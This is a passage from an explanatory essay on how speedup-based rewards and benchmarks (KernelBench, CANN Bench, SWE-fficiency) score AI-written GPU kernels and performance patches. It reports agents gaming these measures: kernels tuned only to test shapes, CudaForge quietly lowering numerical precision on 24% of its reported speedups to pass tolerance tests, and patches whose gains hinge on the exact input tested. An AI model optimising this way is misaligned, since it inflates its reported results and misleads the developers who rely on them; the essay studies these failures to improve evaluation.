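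This is a good argument when the shape is fixed. Many dimensions in a neural network are fixed, but the number of tokens in a request to a language model usually isn't. A developer could compile a separate kernel for each common shape, but the reward should then cover all of those shapes.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), researchers used evolutionary search to optimise kernels for particular input shapes, then timed them on new shapes. The kernels for two simple tasks, a normalisation step and a small network layer, lost some of their advantage, while those for a more complex block from an image classifier kept it. The researchers suggest that in the simple tasks, the search had picked up patterns specific to the original shapes. Alternatively, a complex block may offer more savings that don't depend on shape, such as merging operations.

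Models can also specialise too little. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), researchers asked language models for kernels at ten input sizes, stating the size each time, and generated 20 kernels for each combination of settings. The models mostly reused the same few tiling values at every size, and for matrix multiplication, three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels. A correctness test would not have revealed this reuse, because the share of correct kernels stayed about the same across sizes. Timing kernels at several sizes would reward a model for adapting the tiling to each size, instead of only for finding a value that works at one.

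### Faster than what?

A speedup also depends on which program the new one is compared with. Luo and colleagues' mixture-of-experts kernel, for example, was 92.68 times as fast as its PyTorch reference but only 1.71 times as fast as an expert library's version.

Within a single problem, a fixed baseline doesn't change which program is fastest. The baseline matters more when a developer averages speedups over several problems or when someone is deciding whether to use the result.

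The average speedup also depends on whether the slow kernels are used. *CuTeGen* (2026) compares two agents on 209 tasks. CudaForge's kernels averaged 0.89 times PyTorch's speed, but the average rises to 1.45 if the user keeps PyTorch's version wherever it is faster. The same rule raises the average for CuTeGen's own kernels from 1.71 to 2.16.

Even with one baseline, the type of average can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose agent A makes one program ten times as fast and leaves another unchanged, while agent B makes both 2.2 times as fast. A has the higher geometric mean speedup (3.2 compared with 2.2), but B has the higher harmonic mean (2.2 compared with 1.8) because it removes more of the running time on average (55% compared with 45%). The same thing happens in *Accelerate Bench*, where Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra comes first on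 the main score, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean.

### Scoring against the hardware's limit

Software baselines also get faster over time. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, point out that a kernel with a speedup of 2 over last quarter's library may have a speedup of only 1.4 over the next version, although the kernel hasn't changed. Their benchmark covers 53 operations on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and it scores each kernel between a software baseline and an estimate of the fastest time the chip allows:

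$$\text{score} = \frac{T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_{\text{kernel}} - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_{\text{base}} - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

Their method for finding the limit is similar to the one Nvidia's researchers use to find the minimum times used to detect cheating, but it covers six kinds of unit on the chip and keeps the lowest result across different ways of organising the work. In 63% of the 1,060 test cases, the limit comes from moving data rather than arithmetic.

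A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 4 milliseconds. A kernel that takes 7 milliseconds scores 6/9, or 0.67. If the baseline were 5 milliseconds and the limit were still 4, a kernel that took 4.5 milliseconds would get the same score, because both kernels close half the gap between baseline and limit. Their speedups are 1.43 and 1.11, so a reward based on speedup would be much higher for the first kernel, even though the second had less room to improve.

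But the score still depends on the baseline. If a library update cuts the baseline from 10 milliseconds to 6, the 7-millisecond kernel's score drops from 0.67 to 0.4. Only a score of 1 means the same thing whatever the baseline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the lower end of the scale depends on the software, and plan a tool for updating the baselines.

The limit may also be wrong. It depends on how many calculations the operation needs, and a better algorithm can need fewer than the definition suggests, as AlphaTensor shows. A kernel using Strassen's method could in principle beat a limit based on ordinary matrix multiplication. *CANN Bench* allows scores above 1 but flags them for review, since the cause could be a loose limit, a gap in the model or a cheat.

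The tests vary the inputs much more than KernelBench's do. Each operation has 20 public cases and 80 hidden ones, with arrays of roughly one million to 300 million numbers. In at least half of the public cases, the rows have awkward lengths that slow down data transfers, and many of these lengths are prime so that they don't divide evenly into tiles. A kernel that is fast only at convenient sizes will lose marks on the other cases.

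The full score gives 20% for compiling, 30% for correct results and 50% for speed. A kernel that is correct everywhere and matches the baseline's speed therefore gets 75 out of 100. Gao and colleagues were still preparing the public leaderboard at release and published no model scores.

### Scoring against experts

A hardware limit is hard to calculate for changes to large software projects, so *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) uses human experts as the standard instead. It contains 498 expert changes that made popular Python libraries faster. For each task, an agent receives the library as it was before the change and a slow program that uses it. The agent tries to make the program faster without breaking the library's tests. Its score is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the agent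 scores 0.24.

The table shows what became of the patches from four of the 15 models tested.

| Model | Failed tests | Slower than before | Faster, but behind the expert | Faster than the expert | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 4% | 32% | 46% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% | 0.102 |

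GPT-5.2 beat the expert on more than half of the tasks but scored only 0.148 overall, because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which a few very low results can pull down sharply. If an agent matches the expert on nine tasks and gets no speedup on a tenth task, where the expert's speedup was 100-fold, its overall score is 10/(9 + 100), or 0.09. A score of 0.225 therefore mostly reflects how badly the model does where the expert found a very large speedup, rather than the share of the expert's speedup it typically achieves. Ma and colleagues found that over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited.

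These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3* lists a score of 34.8% for MiniMax M3, presumably equivalent to 0.348.

SWE-fficiency times only the program that the agent was given, so comparing with an expert doesn't show whether a speedup carries over to other inputs. Ma and colleagues found patches that relied on the array shapes or data types in that program, and whose speedups would be lost if the input changed slightly. In one task, the expert rewrote a comparison in the pandas data library to avoid a slow data format, for a 20.5x speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that helps only when no values are missing, for a 2.3x speedup. According to *PerfAgent* (2026), another benchmark, GSO, guards against this by including hidden tests when it averages the speedup.

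### Costs the clock doesn't record

The most obvious loss is in numerical accuracy. *CuTeGen* reports that CudaForge used less precise numbers on 24% of the tasks where it reported a speedup, and that many such kernels can pass KernelBench's tolerance-based tests. A tighter test helps. For 32-bit results, *CANN Bench* normally requires an average relative error below about 0.012%, a limit that a kernel computing in 16 bits would probably exceed.

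An algorithm can also lose accuracy without changing the number format. Fawzi and colleagues calculated a stability factor for the 49-multiplication algorithms that AlphaTensor found with the count reward. A lower factor means a tighter bound on rounding errors. Strassen's method has a factor of 144, and AlphaTensor's algorithms range from 136 to 1,046. A reward based only on the count scores them all equally, and adding runtime to the reward gives the fastest one the highest score, even if it is the least stable.

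Programs can often run faster by using more memory, most simply by storing results for later use. *SWE-Opt* (2026) measures both runtime and memory on several workloads per task, and notes that most benchmarks for whole software projects measure only runtime. *KernelBench-Verified* plots memory savings against speedup for kernels written by seven models. The few kernels that stand out on both measures do so by merging operations limited by memory traffic, which saves time and space by keeping intermediate results out of memory.

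Fawzi and colleagues' timings exclude compilation, which also takes time. If an optimised program takes 30 seconds longer to compile and saves 10 milliseconds per run, it has to run 3,000 times to make up the difference. A search engine would do that quickly, but a script run once a week would take decades.

Readability is harder to measure. Ma and colleagues judged it by reading the patches, and found that the models' changes were often more invasive than the experts' and harder to maintain. Some replaced functions for the whole program or added caches shared across a module. In one pandas task, the expert achieved a speedup of 1.38 with a small change to how a function loops over its data. GPT-5 mini achieved 1.98 by adding a special path that depends on the attributes of the object the function receives. The benchmark scores the model's patch at 1.43 times the expert's, although a pandas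 maintainer might well prefer the expert's patch.
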